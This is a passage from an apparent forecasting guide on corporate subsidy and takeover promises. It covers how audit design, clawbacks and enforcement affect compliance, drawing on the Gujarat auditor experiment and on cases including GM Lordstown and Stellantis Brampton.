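A change of chief executive is a visible warning sign, but it is easy to overrate. Pat Gelsinger, who had announced the Ohio project, left Intel at the end of 2024, and within months of arriving Tan said the company had invested too much, too soon. But the opening had already slipped by two years under Gelsinger, and Intel announced the delay into the 2030s before Tan took over. Weak demand would probably have slowed the project under either of them.

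Whether the company already has the money depends as much on the government as on the company. Jensen explains that political scientists have long argued that a company loses bargaining power once it has built something it can't move. With an upfront grant, the government commits first and loses bargaining power instead. Ohio still has some leverage over Intel. Axios' *Intel's new timeline conflicts with promised deadline* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Intel had not yet received a $300 million water grant or a $475 million tax credit, and that the state could claw back the $600 million or amend the deal. Intel has until the end of 2027 to request an amendment. The state can't take back the public infrastructure, which Senator Moreno's office values at $691 million or more.

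The federal government gave up most of its leverage. It had awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for projects in four states, including $1.5 billion for New Albany, and planned to release the money as Intel reached milestones. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) records that in August 2025 the two sides removed the milestones and Intel received the remaining $5.695 billion at once. In return, the government took shares as part of a deal for 9.9% of the company. Those shares will gain value if Intel prospers, whether or not it finishes the plants in Ohio. Intel is still barred from spending the grant on dividends or share buybacks, but companies easily got around the same kind of restriction in 2005.

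## Finding out who checks the outcome

A company that no longer wants to keep its promise will consider whether anyone would notice a breach. The chance that someone finds out, p in the inequality, depends mostly on who checks. The table lists checking arrangements from the easiest for a company to influence to the hardest.

| Who checks | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Shortfalls it chooses to admit | Anything it leaves out or counts generously |
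| An agency that reads the company's reports | Late reports, arithmetic errors, admitted shortfalls | False figures |
| An auditor that the company hires and pays | Mistakes in the company's records | Problems the client would rather not see in the report |
| An agency that compares the reports with separate records, such as payroll tax filings | Invented workers | Whatever the records don't cover |
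| An auditor that someone else chooses and pays | False figures, and problems the company would hide | Anything outside the auditor's access, and what happens between visits |

The order is not strict. Tax records are a better check on a headcount than most hired auditors, but they contain nothing about pollution. They also have gaps on jobs, since payroll data would not have shown that some of Foxconn's reported employees had rarely entered its buildings.

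When checking is weak, forecasters also need to estimate separately the chance that a company will keep its promise and the chance that the official record will show that it did. The second can be much higher than the first if the company reports on itself.

### What American states check

In January 2012 Good Jobs First published *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), a review of 238 major state subsidy programmes that together cost more than $11 billion a year. The review found that 215 of them (90%) required companies to report on jobs or other results, but in 67 of those 215 (31%), no agency independently verified the reports. Another 23 programmes required no report at all, so 38% of the 238 programmes had no verified results.

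The reviewers counted a programme as verified if officials audited company records, compared job numbers with a separate source such as unemployment insurance records, or asked for proof of spending. Some agencies also inspected sites. A programme got no credit if officials only read what companies sent in, or if its companies faced only the same random tax audits as everyone else.

Verification varied within states as well as between them. North Carolina's Job Development Investment Grant, the programme that paid Ruger, was among the highest-scoring in the country, while two of the state's tax-credit programmes had no independent verification. Texas's Chapter 313 had none either. For a forecaster, the rules of the particular programme are a better guide than the state's general reputation.

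These figures reflect what the rules require more than how officials enforce them. Mattera and colleagues worked from laws, regulations and agencies' answers, and when they asked how strictly officials enforced the rules, many agencies had no data or would not share it. Some of the 148 programmes with a verification procedure may have used it carelessly, which would fit the errors Ohio's auditor found in company reports.

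The count is also almost 15 years old, and Good Jobs First's more recent review did not repeat it. *Financial Exposure* (Tarczynska, Wen and Furtado, 2022) instead examined what 250 state programmes publish. Of these, 154 (62%) named at least some of the companies they supported, up from 55% in 2014. Only 37 published both the jobs promised and the jobs created, the minimum an outsider needs to judge whether a promise was kept. The researchers could not verify the figures that states posted, so the rise in disclosure doesn't show that states check more than they did in 2012.

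### Reports to legislators and reports to the public

Publishing results might still help if it put pressure on companies and officials. De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan (2025), in *Tax Subsidy Disclosure and Local Economic Effects*, tested this by separating two kinds of state law. Internal disclosure laws require the agency that awards a subsidy to report on it to another part of the state government, usually the legislature. External disclosure laws require the agency to report to the public.

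The study covered 48,243 subsidies worth nearly $15 billion in 27 states from 2008 to 2015. These were ordinary tax credits, abatements and grants, averaging about $330,000 each. The researchers measured county-wide employment because they did not have job results for each subsidy.

An earlier draft, De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan's *Tax Subsidy Information and Local Economic Effects* (2022), compares counties where companies had already received a subsidy with counties where companies would receive one later. It leaves out counties that never received subsidies because they probably differ in many other ways, which would make the comparison misleading. With the remaining 1,165 counties, the researchers could test whether employment grew more after a subsidy when a disclosure law applied.

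Subsidies created more jobs where internal disclosure laws applied. According to de Simone and colleagues, a county covered by such a law could have given 1.2 to 1.7 fewer follow-up subsidies for the same employment, saving $419 million to $594 million across the sample. The cost of each new local job fell by up to $8,100. In *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, de Simone said that one subsidy with internal monitoring brought as much benefit as two without it.

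External disclosure laws had little effect, apparently because agencies found ways around them. Some switched to incentives the laws did not cover, and some posted information too late to be useful. De Simone makes the same point in Bloomberg Tax's *Billion-Dollar State Tax Subsidies Call for Better Sunshine Laws* (2025) and argues for better public disclosure. The study is evidence that late and partial disclosure does little, but it does not show how well prompt and complete disclosure would work.

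Legislators may do better than the public because they can summon officials, demand overdue reports and cut an agency's budget. This pressure would give the agency a reason to choose stronger projects and chase companies that fall behind. De Simone suggests that better monitoring might also deter marginal companies from applying.

The size of the effect is uncertain for three reasons. Internal disclosure laws existed at some point in 25 of the 27 states (93%), so few states could serve as a comparison throughout. A state that passes such a law may also tighten its other procedures. And county employment is only an indirect measure of whether a company kept its promise, since a subsidised company could miss its target in a county that was growing for other reasons.

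The study also tests who receives the information but not whether it is true. A legislature that gets a prompt summary of unverified company reports can still be misled.

### The chemical industry checks itself

The US chemical industry created Responsible Care, its code of conduct, to recover public trust after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989. Members of the industry's trade association pledged to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and making production safer. At first, they sent the association confidential assessments of their own progress, so outsiders could not check whether a member was following the codes.

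King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested two predictions about the programme. Supporters expected shared codes and pressure from other members to gradually make good practice normal. Critics expected some companies to benefit from the programme's reputation without improving their own practices. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

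*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) is a later study that used more data, following 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It also took more care to allow for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. To do this, it used characteristics of a company's other plants, which could affect the company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary programmes "counter-productive at worst".

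Pollution from the whole industry was falling in these years. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. As with 33/50, cleaner plants therefore do not prove that the programme worked.

The record on accidents looks better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years, and other researchers cite it as evidence that self-regulation can improve performance. The reason may be that pollution mainly harms the neighbours, while an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company has a reason to prevent accidents whether or not anyone checks.

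By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

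Researchers have used the 2005 rule as a before-and-after test. Vidovic and colleagues compared pollution at members' plants with pollution at other chemical plants between 1995 and 2010, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* applied a similar method to accidents at 1,460 facilities. Comparing members with non-members removes the effect of industry-wide trends, such as a recession or a new federal rule, but not the effect of the new management system and security programme, which applied only to members and arrived just before certification. Responsible Care is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when companies check themselves than of how much an outside certifier helps.

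### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a much cleaner test in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

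The plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

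The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other half went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
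3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be repeated.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison. The percentages here are based on the researchers' estimates across all pollutants.

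| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit on re-checking | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, a report of compliance was correct at most about two-thirds of the time (56 ÷ 85), compared with at most about 92% under the new one. The old reports were even less accurate for soot and dust. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with most readings just below it, but the re-checks found that 59% of plants were over.

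Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups in the same year. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the plants that were paying them directly, so better auditors were not the explanation.

The plants cut pollution in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, reports this as a 28% cut in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by almost half, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

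Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant just over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits raised p for every plant but changed behaviour mainly where q × F, the likely punishment, was already large.

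This experiment is the best evidence available on how to organise an audit, but it tested the four changes together, so the researchers can't say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy mattered, because the pollution auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when that rule began. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks could simply keep the money.

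The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day. Still, the regulator was convinced, and in 2015 it extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom.

The reform led auditors to report many more violations, even as pollution fell. Reported compliance is likely to fall when a government tightens its checks, so a drop does not prove that companies have started to break more promises.

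### When the promise is to hire an auditor

Companies sometimes include an audit in the promise. A company that promises to "commission an independent audit" can technically comply by hiring the most lenient firm it can find, so the wording has to specify more than that an audit will take place.

| Question | Weak term | Stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The agency, by lottery from an approved list |
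| Who pays? | The company, at a price it negotiates | The company pays a fixed fee into a fund, and the agency pays the auditor |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | The company | Only the agency, for stated reasons |
| What can the auditor see? | Documents the company selects | Any relevant record or site, with some visits unannounced |
| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody | A second auditor repeats a random share of the work |
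| Who gets the report? | The company, which may publish a summary | The agency and the company, in full and on the same day |

The terms on choosing, paying and re-checking the auditor come from Gujarat. The others are based on judgement about how a company might get round those three. For example, if the auditor sends the report only to the company, who chose the auditor matters much less.

How many audits the agency should repeat depends on what a dishonest auditor has to lose. Suppose an auditor can earn an extra $1,000 for a false report and would lose $10,000 of future work if a re-check exposed it. If the agency repeats 20% of audits, the expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the auditor gains by lying. If it repeats 5%, the expected loss is $500, so lying is still profitable. If each re-check costs as much as an audit, repeating one in five adds only 20% to the bill.

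A lottery is harder to run in a field with few qualified auditors, or where an auditor needs months to understand the business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A longer term gives the auditor time to learn the business but also to grow close to the client, which makes the re-checks more important. The same problem arises with evaluators who work inside AI companies.

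The researchers accept that concern for reputation can help keep auditors honest under the usual system, particularly where a few large firms dominate the market, because a firm known for false reports will lose clients who want a credible one. But they point out that it has not kept reporting reliable in the United States without oversight. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could win business, since many plants wanted a clean report more than a believable one.

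Asking for the stronger terms before the deal is signed can help a drafter judge whether the company expects to keep its promise. A company that does has less to fear from an auditor it didn't choose. It may still have honest objections about trade secrets or cost, but a confidentiality agreement and a fixed fee can meet most of those. If the company still refuses after the agency has offered both, a forecaster should lower their estimate of the chance that it will deliver.

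## Working out what a broken promise would cost the company

Finding a breach costs the company nothing unless an official demands a penalty and the company pays it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large a penalty the contract allows (F) and how likely the government is to enforce it (q).

### How the type of penalty changes behaviour

| Penalty | What the company loses | How it is likely to respond |
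|---|---|---|
| Full repayment below a cut-off | The whole subsidy, if it falls below a set share of the target | Tries hard to reach the cut-off, then has little reason to do more |
| Repayment in proportion to the shortfall | A share of the subsidy for each missing job | Weighs each job separately |
| Payment only on results | Money it has not yet received | Has to prove that it delivered, and needs its own money to start |
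| Exclusion from later support | Its chance of winning new deals | Takes care if it expects to apply again |
| Court order | The freedom to continue the breach, with punishment for contempt if it disobeys | Usually complies if it can afford to |

Many contracts combine these penalties. Tennessee's template, for example, switches from proportional to full repayment when a company falls below half its promised jobs. If the grant was $10 million for 500 jobs, a company with 250 workers owes $5 million and one with 249 owes $10 million. Cut-offs like this may explain the bunching just above job targets that Dong and colleagues found. But a company that is sure to miss the cut-off will owe the full grant however many workers it keeps, so the penalty gives it no reason to keep any.

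States differ widely in how far a company can fall short of its targets before it loses its credits. Maryland companies had to repay job creation credits if they fell below 95% of their targets over three years, according to Times Free Press' *THE COSTS OF JOBS*. In Ohio, a company that reached half its target had "substantially" met it and could keep its credits, as Smathers explains.

Some penalties also shrink over time. If Foxconn had defaulted completely on its 2017 contract, Wisconsin could have recovered up to $965 million in the early years but only $386 million in the last, about 14% of the maximum the company could have earned by then. Wisconsin's older contract with the retailer Kohl's still allowed the state to recover half near the end. A shrinking penalty credits the company for the years it performed, but it also makes leaving cheapest just as the subsidy runs out.

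Repayment without interest is a weak deterrent even when the government always collects. A company that takes $10 million, fails and returns $10 million five years later has had an interest-free loan. This gives companies a reason to promise more than they expect to deliver, especially when competing for the money. Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research warns that companies that are truthful about their plans may lose out to less truthful ones. Nevada has charged interest on some of the tax relief it recovers, and Michigan's contracts under a 2017 law could add a 10% penalty for false or misleading information.

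Paying a company only after it delivers results avoids most of these problems, as it did for Wisconsin when Foxconn fell short. But a company without money of its own may be unable to start, and one that has to wait for its subsidy may ask for a larger one.

Court orders suit promises that a company can keep if it chooses to, such as continuing to supply a rival, but are less useful for keeping a loss-making business open. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order a Safeway supermarket to keep trading even though its lease required it to, so the landlord could get only damages.

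### A $10 million grant for 500 jobs

Suppose a company received $10 million for creating 500 jobs and hired all 500 people. Demand has since fallen, and keeping 200 of those workers now costs $3 million more than they bring in. Under a proportional clawback, the company would have to repay $4 million if it cut those 200 jobs. That is more than the $3 million it would save, so in theory it should keep them.

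But the company thinks the state has a 70% chance of detecting the shortfall and, if it does, a 50% chance of enforcing the contract. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $1.4 million. The company will cut the jobs unless it expects to lose more than $1.6 million in future support and reputation.

| Contract | Chance of detection | Chance of enforcement | Penalty | Expected penalty | Other losses needed to save the jobs |
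|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | $4m | $1.4m | Over $1.6m |
| State checks every job against tax records | 100% | 50% | $4m | $2m | Over $1m |
| Repayment is automatic once the state finds a shortfall | 70% | 100% | $4m | $2.8m | Over $0.2m |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% | $4m | $4m | None |
| Full repayment below 80% of the target | 70% | 50% | $10m | $3.5m | None |
| Full repayment, enforced half as often | 70% | 25% | $10m | $1.75m | Over $1.25m |

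Better checking and automatic repayment change the result only when they are combined. Paying only for jobs that tax records confirm would have much the same effect.

Requiring full repayment would also persuade the company to keep the jobs, but only if the chance of enforcement stays above 43%. Officials may find it hard to send a $10 million bill to a company that still employs 300 people, so a harsher penalty can reduce the chance of enforcement.

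Excluding the company from later support adds to L. Suppose the company expects to win another $3 million from the state, and the contract automatically bars it from that support if the state finds a shortfall. At a 70% chance of detection, the ban costs the company $2.1 million on average. Adding the original $1.4 million gives $3.5 million, so the company keeps the workers. The ban would add nothing to L for a company that never planned to apply again.

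A 50% chance of enforcement is realistic for some programmes. Smathers reports that Ohio clawed back money from 16 of the 33 job creation grants that its 2015 and 2016 reviews found to be out of compliance. The state was much less likely to claw back tax credits, as its later audits confirmed.

Enforcement doesn't always bring in the full amount either. Tennessee collected only 64% of what it sought. If the company in the example expected to pay the same share, its expected penalty would fall from $1.4 million to $0.9 million.

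### Why governments often do not collect

Officials can often choose whether to penalise a company. In its 2012 review of 238 state subsidy programmes, Good Jobs First found that 178 had some kind of penalty. In 84 of these, officials could waive the penalty or the rules contained exceptions. Another 41 programmes paid only on results, and 19 had little or no way to respond to a broken promise.

A company that misses its target may still employ many people in the state, and officials fear losing those jobs too. When the computer maker HP missed a job target, Arkansas recovered only part of its subsidy and signed a new agreement that encouraged the company to keep hiring. States also worry that clawbacks will put off other investors. Good Jobs First replies that businesses will accept a rule that is simple, fair and evenly enforced. That is plausible, but a governor who wants a particular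 factory may be unwilling to test it.

Embarrassment also discourages officials from demanding the money back, because doing so draws attention to a project they may have announced a few years before. De Simone suggests in the Texas McCombs article that fear of a backlash may be one reason governments avoid disclosing subsidies that could fail to create the expected jobs.

Weak records make it hard to prove a breach. The Times Free Press found that Tennessee relied on companies to report their own progress on many grants, did not check their job figures against labour data and had no penalty for inaccurate ones. The state comptroller also found that the records meant to track jobs for five years were incomplete. A company facing a large repayment can exploit these gaps in court.

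Finally, officials who can amend a contract can prevent a breach instead of forgiving it. Texas, for example, cut one company's job target the day before its deadline. Such changes do not appear in enforcement statistics, so a forecaster who looks only at clawbacks will overestimate q. The forecaster can get a better estimate by listing an agency's last ten or twenty shortfalls, including those it avoided by amending the contract, and counting how many companies paid.

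### General Motors at Lordstown

General Motors received $60.3 million in Ohio tax credits between 2009 and 2016 for its car plant at Lordstown. It had promised to operate the plant through 2028 and to retain 3,700 jobs through 2040, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Demands General Motors Pay Back $60 Million to Ohio* (2020). The company closed the plant in 2019, blaming falling demand for small cars.

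Nobody disputed that the plant had closed, so p was 100%. The state's development officials recommended that GM repay everything. GM asked the state to forgive "all, or a significant portion" of the debt, pointing to a $2.3 billion battery plant it was building nearby with LG Chem.

The attorney general, Dave Yost, wanted GM to repay the full amount. He argued in his brief that if the state accepted GM's excuse, it would have no basis for recovering incentives from any other company. He also put the full repayment at 1% of the $6 billion that GM expected to save by closing the plant. That comparison makes the penalty look too small, because the $6 billion was GM's figure for a wider restructuring that covered several plants and thousands of office jobs. But even if Lordstown accounted for only a tenth of the saving, repaying all the credits would have cost GM about 10% of what it saved by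 closing the plant.

Governor Mike DeWine was more interested in GM's next investment than in repayment. In June 2020 he said, "We don't necessarily have to get that cash back" (The Vindicator's *Talks with GM on payback cordial* (2020)). He later accepted that GM owed the state money, but told the paper that GM had many plants in Ohio and that he hoped it would keep investing there (The Vindicator's *State, GM talk additional investment* (2020)).

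In September 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority ordered GM to repay $28 million, or 46% of the credits, by the end of 2022. GM also had to spend $12 million on local education, community programmes and infrastructure. An official said the authority had considered market conditions and GM's other operations in Ohio, according to The Vindicator's *Ohio orders GM to refund $28M tax cut* (2020). State law allowed it to consider both.

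At the same meeting, the authority granted the battery plant a new tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million over 15 years, in return for 1,000 jobs. The Business Journal's *Tax Authority Says GM Owes $28M for Violating Lordstown Agreement* adds that Ohio had been competing with Tennessee for the plant. The new credit was for a new promise, so it didn't cancel the repayment. Still, GM had broken the old promise without losing the state's future support, so L was small.

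In ProPublica's *Ohio Just Ordered GM to Repay $28 Million in Tax Breaks*, Greg LeRoy, who runs Good Jobs First, called the repayment the biggest clawback his group could point to in the country, though he thought the state should have pursued a full refund. A company drawing up its budget could reasonably conclude that it might have to repay only about half of its tax breaks, even if nobody disputed the breach and the attorney general demanded the full amount.

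### Stellantis at Brampton

Canada is now in a similar dispute with Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Jeep. In 2022 the federal government committed up to C$529 million to help the company retool its plants in Brampton and Windsor, Ontario, for electric vehicles. The Brampton plant has produced no vehicles for about three years. Stellantis had planned to build the Jeep Compass there but moved the work to Illinois during President Trump's trade war, leaving more than 2,000 Canadians without jobs, according to AP's *Canada threatens to sue Stellantis over auto plant sale* (2026).

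In September 2026, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly told Stellantis to find another model for Brampton or repay the money (Rufiange, 2026, *Ottawa à Stellantis : « Assemblez un modèle à Brampton ou remboursez-nous »*). That month, the company said it saw "no long-term business case" for the plant. On 9 November, it announced it was selling the site to Roshel, a Canadian maker of armoured vehicles.

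The government and Stellantis disagree widely on how much the company owes. According to Anderson (2026), in *Canada Says Stellantis Owes It Hundreds Of Millions Of Dollars*, the government had paid about C$220 million for the two plants, and the company has offered C$24 million. Stellantis has said it will return what it received to retool Brampton, while Joly says it owes "hundreds of millions". A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating how much of a shared subsidy the company must repay if it closes one of the plants.

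On 12 November Joly announced that Canada had served Stellantis with a notice of default. The company had 30 days to address the breach, or the government would sue. Two days later she said Stellantis could get more public money if it agreed to keep the plant (Van Dyk, 2026, *Joly says Stellantis could get more government money*). That offer would lower the cost of keeping the promise (C), while the lawsuit would raise the cost of breaking it. The offer might save the jobs, but it also shows other companies that a breach can lead to a better deal.

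The government's position has other weaknesses. Several sources told CTV News that federal officials had known about the sale, which makes their outrage less convincing, though Prime Minister Mark Carney defended his remarks (Richardson, 2026, *PM Carney defends Stellantis remarks*). Lana Payne, head of the union Unifor, complained that the time to stop the sale was in the weeks before its announcement, because reversing it would be "doubly difficult". The government also has other jobs to protect, since Unifor represents about 9,000 workers at the company's Canadian factories (Claims Journal, 2026, *Canada Says Stellantis Owes Hundreds of Millions, Mulls Lawsuit*).

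Joly continued to insist that Stellantis either keep the plant open or face a lawsuit (Global News, *Stellantis meeting ‘challenging’ but ‘productive’, Premier Ford says*, 2026). By 25 November she had called a meeting with the company's negotiator productive, and talks were continuing in Toronto (Wilson, *Joly reports ‘productive meeting’ with Stellantis negotiator as Brampton talks continue*, 2026). The 30 days end around 12 December, and Stellantis expects to complete the sale by the end of the year. Judging by Lordstown, a settlement for part of the money, perhaps combined with new investment, is more likely than full repayment.

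### Kraft, SoftBank and U.S. Steel

Takeovers let us compare promises with and without legal force. When the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2009, it said it believed it could keep open the Somerdale chocolate factory near Bristol, which employed about 400 people and which Cadbury had planned to close. Kraft completed the takeover in February 2010 and announced a week later that it would close the factory after all.

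The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft after the company had already bought Cadbury. The Panel accepted that Kraft had sincerely believed it could save the Somerdale factory, but found that it had no reasonable basis for saying so because it did not know enough about Cadbury's plans. Kraft received bad publicity but paid no fine, and the factory still closed.

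Since 2015 the Panel's rules have distinguished a bidder's stated intentions from its binding undertakings, which the Panel can ask a court to enforce. Japan's SoftBank gave such undertakings in 2016, when it bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double its British workforce within five years.

SoftBank met the headcount target by the deadline in September 2021. Six months later, after a plan to sell Arm to Nvidia collapsed, Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States. This is why a drafter should decide how long jobs must last as well as how many there must be.

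Legal force may not explain why SoftBank kept its promise and Kraft didn't. SoftBank had bought a growing company that needed engineers, so it might have doubled the workforce without an undertaking. Kraft had promised to rescue a factory whose production was already moving to Poland. But the undertaking forced SoftBank to work out in advance what it could deliver, which Kraft had not done.

To win approval under the Investment Canada Act for its 2007 purchase of the Canadian steelmaker Stelco, U.S. Steel made a legally binding promise to maintain employment and raise production for three years. The financial crisis then cut demand for steel, and in 2009 the company broke its promise by shutting down most of its Canadian operations.

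That July the government took U.S. Steel to court, its first such case under the Act. It sought an order requiring the company to comply and a fine of C$10,000 a day for each breach. A year of fines for one breach would total C$3.65 million, which is little compared with the cost of running steel mills that would otherwise be idle. Fixed fines, including California's for AI developers, have the same weakness whenever the company is large enough.

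U.S. Steel spent more than two years challenging the law and lost, but the government settled in December 2011 without collecting a fine. The company promised to keep operating in Canada until 2015, invest another C$50 million and give C$3 million to local communities. In 2013 it announced that it would permanently end steelmaking at its Hamilton plant, and in 2014 its Canadian subsidiary sought protection from creditors. The government won some new commitments through legal action, but it could not restore the jobs during the period for which the company had promised them.

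### Job guarantees in East Germany

The sale of East Germany's state-owned companies was a much larger test of penalties. Between 1990 and 1994 a public agency, the Treuhandanstalt, sold thousands of them, often accepting a low price from buyers that promised to preserve jobs and invest. Buyers promised about 1.5 million jobs and more than 200 billion Deutschmarks of investment, and many contracts set a penalty for each missing job. The agency and its successor often renegotiated when a buyer ran into trouble, so the penalties in the contracts overstate what buyers could expect to pay.

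In *Committing to Grow*, Akcigit, Alp, Diegmann and Serrano-Velarde (2023) examined the effects of the job targets. Companies that had promised more jobs probably differed from others in other ways too, so the researchers used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the target from those differences. They estimated that a binding target raised a company's annual employment growth by 22 percentage points and its productivity growth by 14 points. Companies with binding targets were also 3.6 percentage points more likely to close.

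The productivity result is surprising, since a company forced to keep extra workers might be expected to become less efficient. The researchers' explanation is that owners who must pay the workers anyway have more reason to invest in making them productive. Owners who can't make them productive enough may give up, which would explain the extra closures. In the researchers' model, the gains outweigh the closures, and without the targets, total employment would have been 15% lower after ten years.

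This is the strongest evidence that penalties can change what a company does after it signs. But the contracts were unusual because the buyers were taking over existing workforces in a collapsing economy, where many would otherwise have cut jobs quickly. An American company building a new plant usually has to hire workers rather than keep existing ones, and may have other sites to choose from.

### Do clawbacks raise compliance or deter applicants?

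A clawback can raise a programme's completion rate without leading more companies to keep their promises. Suppose 100 companies apply for subsidies and 60 would keep their promises. If a new clawback deters 20 of the other 40 from applying, the completion rate rises from 60% to 75%, although the same 60 companies deliver.

That can still save the state money on promises that would have failed. But a clawback could discourage a company with a risky project that needs the subsidy, while a company that had already decided to build has little to fear. In that case the completion rate would rise while additionality fell. Smathers points out that states may also have to offer larger subsidies to make up for the risk of a clawback.

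To separate these effects, researchers would need to track the number and quality of applications as well as the results, ideally in similar states that introduced clawbacks at different times. The evidence on American clawbacks is much weaker than that. Enforcement counts such as Ohio's cover only companies that took the money and then broke their promises. States with strict clawbacks also often have better checking. Mattera and colleagues found that even states with adequate monitoring often failed to act decisively, so comparing programmes by their written rules would group enforced penalties with unenforced ones.

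A forecaster should give little weight to a clawback that an agency has never used. If the agency regularly collects and the penalty is large compared with the cost of keeping the promise, raising the estimate by five to ten percentage points is a reasonable judgement, though no study provides that range. The adjustment should be smaller if the starting rate comes from the same programme, because its past results already reflect the clawback.

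## Weighing publicity and reputation

When a penalty is small or the government is unlikely to enforce it, a company's main reason to keep an unprofitable promise is L, the future support and reputation it would lose by breaking it. The record of subsidy deals gives little support to the common belief that companies will keep a publicly announced promise to avoid embarrassment. Independent news coverage had no clear link with whether listed companies met their job targets, and most of Michigan's front-page deals fell far short.

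Announcements and outcomes attract different amounts of attention. A company gets good publicity from an announcement whether or not it later delivers, so the publicity gives it a reason to make a promise but not to keep it. Suppose a company gains goodwill worth $10 million by announcing a target, and would lose all of it if the public learned that it had failed. Its expected loss from failing is $300,000 if there is a 3% chance that anyone reports the failure, and $5 million if the chance is 50%.

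### What became of 1,041 emissions targets

The 3% is close to what researchers found for corporate climate targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their targets and progress to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. The researchers included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. They sorted the companies by what each had last reported.

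| Outcome | Rule | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The company reported that it had reached the target | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | The company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | The company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 320 (30.7%) |

A company with several targets counted as failed if it missed any of them. The study left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

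A dropped target did not always mean failure. Hyundai replaced its 2020 target with targets for 2030 and 2050 to match the Korean government's goals and the Paris Agreement. Finnair, by contrast, had promised to cut its emissions relative to output by 17%, but by 2019 it was only about halfway there and said the target looked unreachable. It reported no result for 2020, and Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* found that it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

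The outcome could be calculated from emissions data for 117 of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, and 63% of those 117 would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 companies in the sample (28%) missed their targets, more than three times the 88 recorded failures. This estimate is rough because the calculation wasn't possible for intensity targets.

Very few of these outcomes reached the public. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all had met their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Of those 78, 26 acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". The media covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already admitted them. The researchers found no coverage of the targets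 that disappeared.

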